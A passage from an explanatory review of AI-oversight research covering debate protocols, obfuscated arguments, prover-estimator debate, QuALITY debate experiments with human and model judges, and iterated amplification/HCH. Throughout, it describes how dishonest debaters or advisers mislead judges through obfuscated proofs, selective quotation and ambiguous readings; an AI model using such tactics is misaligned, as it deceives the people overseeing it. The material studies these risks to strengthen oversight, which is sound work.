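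The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false. But to say which one, he would have to know where the factors are, and nobody can find them. He can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test is reliable.

The judge therefore sees much the same thing whether the argument is honest or dishonest. One debater says that a claim is true, and the other says that it is very likely true but might not be. If she checks a few steps, they will all be correct in the honest proof and almost certainly correct in the dishonest argument. Judging each step more skilfully wouldn't help her, because the steps she checks are sound.

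Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain to the judge that checking a proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. The judge could then expect the debater to find any mistake in the proof, but not to find the factors. The physics arguments contained no such clue. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, every question they were studying allowed an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one. When a commenter asked whether they had tested this by showing the arguments to other experts, Barnes said they hadn't done so systematically.

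Honest arguments were also long, and a single error could undermine them. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two, and each had around 30 claims before it was half complete. In a third, they expected the honest side to lose at one claim because its author hadn't thought enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available to support that claim.

They also found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a leaf judgment to favour the honest debater, which they thought was probably an unreasonable demand. The threshold is this high because of the scoring rule. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a 99.99% chance of being true and his opponent gives it 96%. If the claim is true, the honest debater gains very little, since both were nearly right. If it is false, he loses heavily. Under the usual logarithmic rule, the judge must be about 99.3% sure of the claim before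 the honest debater comes out ahead on average. A judge who has never studied buoyancy will rarely be that sure of a claim about it.

A commenter suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance and then quote from each other's. Barnes agreed that this works and said it was close to how she would run debate in practice. But the method works only for arguments short enough to write out. She and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in MA. MA is essentially NP with a judge who can also toss coins, and most theorists expect it to be far smaller than PSPACE or NEXP.

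### Reasoning and experience

A hypothesis that Barnes and Christiano work from may explain why the expert can't just say how she knows. It is that there are broadly two ways to know something, step-by-step reasoning (as in logic or computation) and learning from data and generalising. They conclude that debate mainly checks step-by-step reasoning.

For example, a physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that a certain approach will make things messy. That feeling is a good reason to distrust an argument that takes the approach, but she can't break it down into steps for a judge. Barnes made the same point to Filan about AI systems. If a model relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout its training data, someone would have to go through all of that data to check the rule. In effect, the judge lacks a fact that is spread over so many examples that no debater could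 quote it.

Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write an argument that would justify the same confidence to a layperson. For knowledge gained from data, they were looking at other methods, such as learning the prior.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of obfuscated arguments by changing the rules so that the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this for the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that the judge can answer directly. Alice gets a reward only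 if she got the direction right, and the reward is larger the further Bob's probability was from the judge's answer.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims. Nine are true, and neither debater knows which one is false. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does this again in the next round, he will be off by about 1 point, and she gains almost nothing. In the RSA-2048 debate, Bob could give the claims about factors below and above X roughly even odds. The dishonest debater would need to know where the factors are to gain from this.

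Bob's probabilities for the subclaims have to fit the one he gave for the claim they support, so he can't simply call everything unlikely. Alice earns a reward if she correctly predicts how his probabilities fail to fit. The rewards grow from round to round, so if Bob lies for a while and then switches to the truth, an honest Alice wins back more than she has lost.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who holds her to a low average score with only moderately more computation. This holds only if each claim splits into a few subclaims, because the limit on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten. The proof also doesn't provide a way to build Bob, because its construction uses the true answers, so training would have to find him.

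An honest Alice needs a stable argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend too much on any one subclaim. Suppose each answer to a subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. This definition comes from a later version of the paper, in which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their original definition.

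For example, suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies, or one sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. ρ is therefore 4, however many studies there are. If the claim instead requires 100 subclaims to all be true, ρ is 100.

Barnes and Christiano wrote in 2020 that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search at random for flaws, or robust enough to survive a few of them. Stability makes robustness precise. But the honest physics arguments were fragile, because any one of dozens of claims could bring down the conclusion. If all of an honest Alice's arguments are less stable than the rules allow, she loses on average even though she is right. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the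 protocol returning no answer. The paper notes that this is safe, but that the protocol isn't very useful if it happens for many of the questions people care about.

The judge now answers one small question and never has to decide who argued better. In one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' examples, a debate about a large piece of software comes down to which version of a library the live system uses. The judge doesn't need to understand the software, but she must be able to look up the version. In the formal protocol, a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence, which guards against shifting meanings in the same way as cross-examination. The protocol doesn't prevent the judge from misreading that evidence, and Buhl and colleagues list good human input as a separate assumption.

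### A limit on fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler rules for the same stable problems. Alice says which subclaims are true. Bob either shows that her argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. He uses the argument's structure to calculate each subclaim's chance of being picked, so he doesn't need to know which are false. If Alice is wrong about the drug, at least a quarter of the studies she calls favourable are not favourable, and Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one of them.

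These rules work for every individual question, while the 2025 guarantee for Bob holds only on average over many questions. Under these rules, honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in the 2025 version the strategy that works for Bob can depend on Alice's.

However, the judge has more work to do, because a single debate with ρ equal to 4 and three rounds might catch a false claim only one time in 64. The developers would then need about 190 debates to catch it with 95% probability, and each can end in a leaf judgment. Li and colleagues treat these judgments as correct by definition, but a real judge will make mistakes. If she wrongly rejected one true claim in a hundred, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 190 debates about 85% of the time. The developers could ask several people to make each judgment, but that wouldn't help if they all shared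 a misconception about buoyancy.

The judge also needs some knowledge of method. Before the debate starts, everyone has to agree on how the subclaims settle the main claim, and Li and colleagues require this to be easy for a person to verify. In the drug example, the judge has to know whether support from a majority of published studies is a good enough reason to believe the drug works, but she doesn't have to read all the studies.

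Li and colleagues also prove that no rules can do much better if human judgment is treated as an oracle. For an argument with d rounds, Bob and the judge together must query the oracle on the order of ρ^d times. If every subclaim has to be true, that is as many queries as the argument has leaves, so debate saves no queries compared with checking every leaf.

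## Debates about a text the judge cannot see

The judges of the physics debates could read the whole puzzle and still struggle with its concepts. In most later experiments on debate, researchers ask the judge about a short story they don't let her read. She lacks domain facts, but she needs no training to understand them once somebody supplies them.

The stories come from QuALITY, a reading test with multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. Its makers tested the questions on readers with unlimited time and on readers with only 45 seconds to look at the text. If all the unhurried readers get a question right and most of the hurried ones get it wrong, the question has a clear answer that is hard to find by skimming. Debate experiments keep the right answer and one tempting wrong answer, so a judge who guesses will be right about half the time.

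### Judges with a few minutes to read

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, let 194 Mechanical Turk workers judge with access to the full story, but only for 90 seconds, far too little time to read it through. Fourteen hired writers had read the stories beforehand. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for the wrong one, in at most 500 characters, with up to three quotations. Judges could click on a quotation to jump to its place in the story. They rotated through three conditions, seeing the story alone, with the quotations, or with both the quotations and the arguments.

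For about half the questions, the wrong answer had fooled most of the hurried readers and had also seemed the most tempting to the unhurried ones. On these, the judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The order was the same for the other questions, so good quotations helped the judges but adding arguments did not help them further. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had mistrusted and ignored the arguments.

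Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because neither writer replied to the other. Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They hired 32 judges, kept the 16 who did best in a pilot, gave them up to five minutes for each judgment and allowed them to abstain. The judges answered 74.8% of the questions correctly with the story and the quotations, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and rebuttals. When the researchers changed the payments to encourage abstaining, the judges answered 66.7% correctly without the arguments and rebuttals and 64.7% with them. Neither difference was statistically significant.

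These judges were limited more by time than by access to the facts. A judge with five minutes and a pointer to the right page can do much of the reading herself, so an argument helps her only if she learns more from it than she would from reading the text in the same time. The two experiments therefore provide little evidence about judges who can learn the facts only through the arguments.

### Judges who never see the story

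In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), only the debaters could read the story, and judges saw just what the debaters wrote and the lines they quoted. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's student debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges could rarely guess the answer from the question alone, and in 91% of the debates their opening estimate for each answer was between 45% and 55%.

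A debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quotation. After each round, the judge estimated how likely each answer was, asked any questions she had, and decided whether to continue. Debate was compared with "consultancy", in which the judge talked to a single adviser. A coin flip decided whether the adviser had to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and the judge didn't know which. He got twice the space, so she read about as much per round as in a debate. Michael and colleagues also ran both conditions with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as debater or adviser, but all the judges were human.

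| Condition | Judgments | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| One human adviser | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| One GPT-4 adviser | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

With human experts, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The comparison was also imperfectly controlled, because the consultancies started about four months after the debates and involved a somewhat different mix of people. Michael and colleagues estimate that someone with full access to the story would score about 92.5%.

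The single adviser looks worse in the judges' scores than in the 74% figure. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time she prolonged the session. Answering "50%" at the start and leaving would have earned her −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, but those who questioned a human adviser averaged −1.24, so they would have done better on average by answering "50%" without listening to him. The extra rounds lowered their average by at most about 0.2 points. The rest of the shortfall came from judges being confident in the wrong answer, which a logarithmic score penalizes heavily.

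GPT-4 was bad at convincing judges of wrong answers. When it defended the wrong answer as an adviser, judges were still right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it defended the right one. By comparison, dishonest human advisers fooled the judge in 40% of cases. As a debater, GPT-4 also used quotations inefficiently, since 35% of the text it quoted repeated material it had already used.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a clearer result from model debaters by making them more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of it picked the version most likely to convince a judge. Each debate had three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. The 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% of the time after a consultancy.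 Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, but this was on a separate set of 24 questions. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, the figures were 76% for debate, 54% for consultancy and 48% without help.

In earlier tests, people who could read the story scored 89% on similar questions, and Khan and colleagues expect that readers would do at least as well on theirs. Debate closed almost the whole gap in accuracy between a judge without help and a judge with the text if readers would score 89%, or 70% of the gap if they would score 100%. Letting the judge question the debaters did not change her accuracy, which is surprising, since she could have asked about whatever she was unsure of.

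Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, and found that the judge became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive advisers. Michael and colleagues saw the same pattern when comparing GPT-4 with skilled people. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports experiments that trained the debaters instead of choosing among their arguments. Judges again became more accurate as the debaters improved, even when each side wrote a single argument with no reply. Models trained against an opponent left the judge better informed than models trained to persuade her on their own, although she read one argument from each side in both cases. Rebuttals may therefore matter less than Parrish and colleagues suspected, as long as the debater has learned to argue against an opponent.

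### How verified quotations supply missing facts

A judge who can't see the story has no obvious way to tell a true account of it from an invented one, so the experiments check quotations for her. In Khan and colleagues' version, a debater marks the words it claims to be quoting. A simple program then looks for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judge sees the quotation labelled "verified" if there is a match and "unverified" if there isn't, and her instructions are to trust only verified quotations.

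The program checks only that the quoted words occur in the story, but that tells the judge something about the hidden text without her trusting either debater. She also needs surprisingly little of the text. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, the quotations covered an average of 3.5% of the story, or fewer than 1,000 characters out of nearly 28,000. Because the debaters find the passages and the program verifies the quotations, the judge only has to work out what they mean.

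Khan and colleagues tested how much of the benefit comes from the quotations by showing a GPT-4-Turbo judge only the arguments, only the quotations, or both. The judge was least accurate with only the arguments, because a dishonest debater could lie more easily. It was most accurate with only the quotations, so the arguments evidently helped dishonest debaters more than honest ones. They still kept the arguments in their main experiments because that format is more natural for human judges. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on the quotations.

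This agrees with the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, where quotations helped and arguments didn't. It also suggests that success on QuALITY comes more from fetching evidence than from exposing flaws in an opponent's reasoning, which is the part of debate that the theory relies on. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues make this criticism in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They add that extra rounds of debate did not help Khan and colleagues' model judges, as one would expect if the debaters can quote the decisive lines in their opening statements. They also doubt that people supervising a superhuman AI system would have such a convenient tool for checking quotations.

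An opponent helps the judge in a way that quotations can't. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human advisers quoted 5.8% of the story, more than two debaters together, but the advisers' judges did worse. Michael and colleagues attribute this to the judge having no reason to believe an adviser's unsupported claims, which means the adviser has to prove everything. In a debate, the judge can give some credit to a claim that the opponent had the chance to refute and didn't.

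The judges' mistakes support the same conclusion. In about half of the wrong verdicts after Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, and 74% of those after Khan and colleagues' consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. After debates, the most common problem in both experiments was that the honest debater had overlooked good evidence or chosen poor quotations (46% of wrong verdicts in the first experiment and 67% in the second). A better debater could avoid this mistake even if the judge did nothing differently, but a more skilful dishonest adviser would only hide the evidence better. Michael and colleagues' percentages are rough because they rest on only about 25 wrong verdicts in each condition.

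### Questions that quotations cannot settle

Some answers don't appear in any line of the story. Khan and colleagues judged that in 26% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. In 14%, it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. (A verdict could fall into both groups.)

A question in Parrish and colleagues' two-turn experiment shows one way this can happen. An alien ship has captured some people, and the judge must decide what the ship is most concerned about. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quotes the ship's warning that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and adds that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The quotation is genuine, but the story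 never mentions bounty hunters. The opposing writer points this out but can't prove it with a quotation, because the judge would have to read the whole story to confirm it.

In a debate about a hidden story, the honest debater can get around this by challenging the opponent to quote one line that mentions bounty hunters. If the opponent quotes none, the judge can reasonably conclude that there isn't one, since the opponent has read the story and would benefit from quoting it. She can't reason this way with a single adviser. If he shows her no evidence against his answer, there may be none, or he may be hiding it. Khan and colleagues describe this difficulty in their consultancies.

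Quotations also leave questions of tone and motive open. One of Khan and colleagues' debates is about how the narrator of a story regards Ildwar Gorb, a man who claims to be an alien. The narrator thinks Gorb is a fraud, and says that he "wasn't buying it, even if I could appreciate his cleverness intellectually". A debater arguing that the narrator despises Gorb can quote the first half of this sentence, and one arguing that the narrator admires Gorb can quote the second. The program would mark both quotations as verified. It would also mark a joke or a character's lie as verified. To help with context, Michael and colleagues listed the quotations for the judge in the order they appear in the story, but she still had to imagine everything in between.

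The choice of questions kept such cases relatively rare. Both Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues used only questions that all the unhurried readers had answered correctly, and Khan and colleagues also required those readers to agree that the question was unambiguous. Their accuracies therefore apply to questions that the text clearly settles. Outside fiction, there may be no text that settles the question, and then a verified quotation can't replace the missing fact.

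### Judges who see everything the debaters see

Khan and colleagues hid the story partly because debate didn't help when the judge could see everything the debaters could. When Claude 2, a weaker model, judged GPT-4's debates about exam questions, it did no better than it did without them. When GPT-4 was both debater and judge, debate did worse on nine of ten tests than simpler ways of asking it the question. On a set of very hard science questions, the debaters didn't know enough to make a persuasive case.

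Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this difference on a larger scale. They ran debates on 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, including QuALITY, only the debaters saw the article or explanation containing the answer, and they could quote from it, with the same kind of automatic check on their quotes. In five others, the judge read the same text as the debaters, so the debaters' only advantage was greater ability. Those five covered school mathematics, logic puzzles, exam questions, common misconceptions and hard science. The ninth set combined text with images that everyone could see.

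The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were also all models, ranging from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone, which on the hidden-source questions means without the source.

| Judge | Only debaters see the source | Judge and debaters see the same text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
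| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Debate worse |

When only the debaters saw the source, debate helped every judge except the weakest. None of them did as well after a debate as after reading the source themselves, so debate is a poor substitute for the source if the judge has time to read it. When everyone saw the same text, the results were mixed. Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow the debates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters, so the two middle rows are the most informative. In those rows, debate helped a little or not at all. On the questions with images, debate made no significant difference compared with answering alone.

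Kenton and colleagues help to explain this by examining individual mistakes. They read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, as judge, had picked the wrong answer. Each puzzle gives the premises and asks which of two chains of deduction is correct, so the judge has all the facts it needs. In 11 of the 12 debates, the judge made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often already pointed out the real flaw in the opponent's argument, and the judge still ruled for the opponent. The debate had narrowed the dispute to one step, as intended, but the judge decided that step wrongly.

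In 12 failed debates about common misconceptions, the problems were more varied. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its case, much like the shifting meanings in the physics debates. Only one debate required verified outside information to settle.

These results come from models from 2023 and early 2024, and newer models are far stronger as both debaters and judges. The mixed results therefore don't rule out that debate can help a judge who reasons less well than the debaters. Khan and colleagues thought the weaker judge's reasoning was limiting how well debate worked in their test, and they recommended repeating it with the next generation of models. Kenton and colleagues suggested another remedy, training the judges to judge debates. Their judges had learned mostly from answering questions directly, so they had little practice weighing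 opposing arguments.

### How hard it is to beat a single adviser

Debate beat consultancy on both the shared-text and the hidden-source questions, but consultancy is a weak baseline because its adviser must argue for the wrong answer half the time, even if it knows the right one. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested an adviser that argues for the answer it thinks is right. On the hidden-source questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the right answer 88% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would also be right 88% of the time, even without understanding the arguments.

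In the debates, one debater defended the answer it believed, and the other had to oppose it. On the hidden-source questions, judges were less accurate after these debates than after hearing the single adviser. On the shared-text questions, the strongest judge did about equally well either way, and the weaker judges did worse after debates. An opponent sometimes talks the judge out of a correct answer, which a single honest adviser never does.

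On questions that the stronger model got wrong, however, judges usually accepted the single adviser's answer, but rejected it much more often when an opponent argued against it. Debate is meant for training models, and if the judge approves whatever the adviser answers, training will reinforce the model's mistakes along with its correct answers. A developer therefore has more reason to use debate for training, but may prefer the adviser when they only need an answer.

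People can also benefit considerably from a single imperfect adviser. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while working on difficult tasks. The participants did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they had done without it. Much of consultancy's poor performance may therefore come from the instruction to lie half the time. Michael and colleagues chose that instruction to represent the worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which the model learns only to sound right.

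### Trials on factual claims

A fictional story has the advantage that the judge knows nothing about it beforehand, whereas people usually have some knowledge and opinions about the subjects of real questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a trial in which people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, after either a debate or a consultancy with AI systems. Its main finding is that debate helped people assess the claims. The debaters could refer to evidence, but the judges could not see the scientific articles behind the claims or look anything up, so they had to rely on the debaters' arguments. A judge therefore has to take more on trust when a debater cites an article than when a debater quotes a verified line from a story.

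The same paper includes a second test, on climate claims, in which all the judges were models. Accuracy on this set can be misleading, because 146 of the 184 claims were true, so a judge who called every claim true would have been right 79% of the time.

In the 2026 trial by Carro and colleagues, which used a more recent model, debate also helped the human judges and a single adviser didn't. These judges' accuracy after a debate was about 30 percentage points below that of Khan and colleagues' judges. The tasks differ too much to say how much of this gap comes from the missing story quotations. Many of Carro and colleagues' judges had a false belief to overcome, whereas Michael and colleagues' judges had almost no opinion at the start. The newer trials support the finding that, when the judge lacks facts, debate works better than an adviser who may be lying. They are much weaker evidence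 about a judge who has the facts but can't reason well enough to use them, because Carro and colleagues' two model judges moved in opposite directions.

### Missing text and missing expertise

When a judge can't see a story, quotations are unusually good at giving her what she is missing. Any adult can understand a sentence saying that the ship's masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The judge already has the language, common sense and a lifetime of experience with stories, so she only needs to be shown the right lines.

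A verified quote may not give the judge the expertise needed to understand it. Suppose a malpractice debate depends on a verified line from the patient's file that reads "INR 6.2". INR measures how slowly blood clots, and doctors usually aim for a value between 2 and 3 in patients who take the blood thinner warfarin. A doctor would see that this patient was at risk of serious bleeding. A judge without medical training would know that the line is in the file but not what it means. The honest debater can explain it, but nobody has verified the explanation, and the dishonest debater can offer a different one. Quoting a textbook might help, but only if the judge can understand it and see that it applies to this patient.

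One of Kenton and colleagues' hidden-source tasks comes close to this situation. It uses very hard questions from biology, chemistry and physics, and the debaters can quote from an expert's explanation of the right answer. This turns some of the missing expertise into text. But somebody who knew the answer had to write the explanation first, and a real dispute at the limits of human knowledge won't come with one. Khan and colleagues raise the related problem that much of a strong model's knowledge may be spread through its training in a form that it can't easily cite and no tool can easily check.

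To separate the two gaps, researchers could show the same debates, with the same verified quotations, to judges with and without training in the subject. If both groups did equally well, the quotations would be enough. If only the trained judges benefited, the untrained judges would lack the knowledge to interpret the quotations. Researchers can't run this test on QuALITY because judges can't have expertise in a story they haven't read.

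## Amplification: answering a subquestion with help

In iterated amplification, the person gets only what she asks for, whereas a debate judge can wait for the debaters to bring her the decisive line or claim. The person asks the model a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, so that each answer can guide her next question. Hubinger writes Amp(M) for a person working with access to a model M. Training aims to make M answer on its own as Amp(M) does.

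The procedure is repeated because each time the model improves, the person can use it to answer harder questions, and the model can then learn from those answers. Suppose the person can add only two numbers at a time. The untrained model's answers are useless to her, so at first it can learn only the sums she works out herself. Once it has learned these, she can add four numbers by asking it for the sum of each pair and adding the two results. The model then learns to add four numbers directly, which lets her add eight. After 20 rounds, the model can add about a million numbers, even though she still adds only two at a time herself.

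The trained model answers directly, without the subquestions. Christiano and colleagues point out that its method may be very different from the person's. They consider this flexibility important because solving an interesting problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than solving it as a whole.

They tested the training on five computational puzzles. One puzzle uses a table that maps each of 64 items to one of the same 64, and asks where an item ends up after, for example, 40 moves. That question can be split into where the item is after 20 moves and where another 20 moves lead from there. Further splits eventually reach a single move, which the table gives directly. The model learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on the right answers. Training on right answers took tens of millions of them, whereas amplification consulted the source of its decompositions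 only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle. A second model learned to imitate those decompositions and did the rest of the splitting.

However, the source was a hand-written program standing in for the person. Its programmers already knew how to split each puzzle, and whenever the program looked something up, it got the correct entry. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn stably from its own improving answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

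### The bottom of the tree and the levels above

The questions form a tree, and what a person needs depends on her position in it. At a leaf, she answers without help, so she needs the relevant facts and enough reasoning ability to answer one small question. Higher up, she may need few facts of her own, but she has to see how to split her question, word each subquestion so that someone without her context can answer it, and combine the answers.

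Christiano and colleagues use the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. The person at the top might ask which design is more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong. Someone who receives the question about cost asks about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Near the bottom, somebody estimates an interest rate or finds out what a comparable project cost. That person can do her job without knowing how to plan a transit system. The person who splits up the cost question has to realise that disruption counts as a cost, because if she doesn't ask about it, nobody below her will bring it up. The person at the top also has to weigh the answers against each other, which involves value judgments, such as how much risk is acceptable.

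Once the model is good enough, the person can ask it to suggest subquestions or help combine the answers. Christiano and colleagues require only a small improvement from this teamwork. If ten copies of the model coordinated by a person do 10% better than one copy alone, the model still has something to learn from. The copies can work one after another, and they shouldn't compete for advantage because training rewards each copy only for solving the problem it gets. But the person's way of splitting questions must keep improving on the model's unaided answers, or the model will have nothing better to imitate.

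Nobody in the tree has to read all the material. For a question about the risks in a hundred-page design document, Christiano and colleagues would let each person look at small parts of it as needed, and hope that the leaves depend only on isolated facts. This greatly reduces how much any one person has to read and remember. But the people higher up have to direct others to the right pages without having read them.

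### A tree of copies

If the training worked perfectly and continued forever, the model would answer any question exactly as the person would if she could consult the model. In effect, she would be consulting a copy of herself, who could consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, named this ideal HCH, a recursive acronym for the paper's title.

Each copy has limited time, perhaps an hour, and knows only the question she receives and the answers to her own subquestions. If each copy asks three subquestions, a tree with ten levels below the top contains 88,573 copies. The developers don't need to assemble that many people, because in each round of training one person (or a model imitating her) works with the current model, whose answers replace those of the copies further down.

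In weak HCH, the copies exchange only ordinary text, which must be short enough for a copy to read and write. In strong HCH, they can also exchange pointers, which refer to texts that may be far too long to write out.

### One machine step per person

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger proves that weak HCH, like plain debate, can solve every problem in PSPACE, even if each person in it does almost no thinking. The proof applies the snapshot method described earlier to a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and a short list of rules. Each rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, given the machine's current state and the symbol under the head.

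For example, a machine with two working states can find out whether a string contains an even number of 1s. It starts in the state "even" and switches state whenever it reads a 1. Five people can run it on the string 101:

| Person | What she receives | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original question | Sets the machine to "even" at the first symbol |
| 2 | "Even", reading 1 | Switches to "odd" and moves right |
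| 3 | "Odd", reading 0 | Keeps "odd" and moves right |
| 4 | "Odd", reading 1 | Switches to "even" and moves right |
| 5 | "Even", reading a blank | Answers yes |

The first four people each write down the new state, the position of the head and the contents of the tape, and send them on as a subquestion. They then repeat the answer they get back. The fifth person's answer is right because the machine stops at that step, so the other four are right too. This works for any machine that eventually stops.

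A problem in PSPACE needs only a polynomial amount of tape, so each person has time to copy the tape. The chain of people can still be enormously long, because the machine may pass through a large share of the tape's possible arrangements before it stops. A tape of 100 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, has more than 10^30 arrangements.

Problems in EXP may need an exponentially long tape, which nobody could copy. Hubinger's later proof avoids this by never passing on the whole tape. A person might be asked what state the machine is in at step 5,000 and which symbol the head has just written. She asks for the state and the symbols around the head at step 4,999, then applies one rule. Other people answer questions about what is written a certain distance from the head at a certain step. The step numbers and distances can be huge and still easy to write down, since even 2^100 has only 31 digits.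 The person at the top asks about a step so late that the machine must have stopped by then. With the pointers of strong HCH, the tape can be as long as necessary, and the tree can solve every problem that some computer program is guaranteed to solve eventually.

The people in Hubinger's example need hardly any reasoning depth because they all know the machine's rules and the first person knows that the machine answers the question. Nobody has such rules for comparing transit systems, and writing them would require first working out how to compare them.

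The proof also assumes that nobody makes a mistake. If each person had a one-in-a-million chance of making one, a chain of a million people would contain at least one mistake 63% of the time. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their puzzles, where accuracy fell slightly with each additional level because each right answer depended on several right answers from the level below.

### Subquestions that go in circles

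The machine proof works partly because every subquestion is one step closer to the end. A commenter on *AI safety via market making* gave an example of what can happen otherwise. The first person has to work out 100 + 100 and asks a second, a copy of herself, for 2 × 100. The second turns this back into 100 + 100 and asks a third copy. The third has no one to ask and answers 150, so the second and then the first also answer 150.

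The first two people made no logical error, because 2 × 100 does equal 100 + 100, but they got no closer to an answer. A longer chain wouldn't help as long as everyone keeps rewording the question in the same way, because each person would still pass up the last person's guess. Nobody can notice the loop, since each person sees only the question in front of her. Giving the last person more time to think might help.

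The loop also means that training may not have a single correct target. Suppose the model answers 150 to both questions. Whichever question the person receives, she asks the model the other one and gets 150, so her answer matches the model's. They would also match if the model answered 200 to both, or 7 to both. An answer that reproduces itself like this is called a fixed point. A commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH* suspected that HCH has many fixed points, some of which might be weird. Hubinger agreed in the market-making discussion that this can happen if people don't break problems into smaller ones. He added that whatever selects among the fixed points could then have a lot of influence over the final answer.

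The usual remedy is to require that subquestions get smaller until a person can answer them directly. For 100 + 100, she could ask separately for the sums of the ones, the tens and the hundreds. Each sum involves only single digits, so a person at a leaf can answer it. Hubinger thinks that, at least in theory, a person can arrange this for any question a computer could answer. The other commenter doubted that people could do it in practice. In arithmetic, the number of digits shows which question is smaller, but it isn't obvious whether "Which routes will be crowded?" is smaller than "Which design is more useful?"

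One of Christiano and colleagues' puzzles breaks the rule about smaller subquestions and still works. The task is to find the shortest route between two points in a network of one-way links. To find the first stop, the program sends the model the same question again. It then checks that the suggested stop is directly linked to the starting point, compares it with another suggestion, which is sometimes a random neighbour, and keeps the better one. Repeating the question does no harm here because a bad suggestion may be replaced by a better one each time. In the 100 + 100 loop, nobody compares 150 with another answer. So a person may be able to do without smaller subquestions if she can test the answers she gets back.

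A debate judge has some protection against loops because she sees the whole path from the original question to the disputed claim. If a debater defends one claim with a second and the second with the first, the opponent can point this out, as long as the loop is short enough to fit in the debate.

### Finding a decomposition and recognising one

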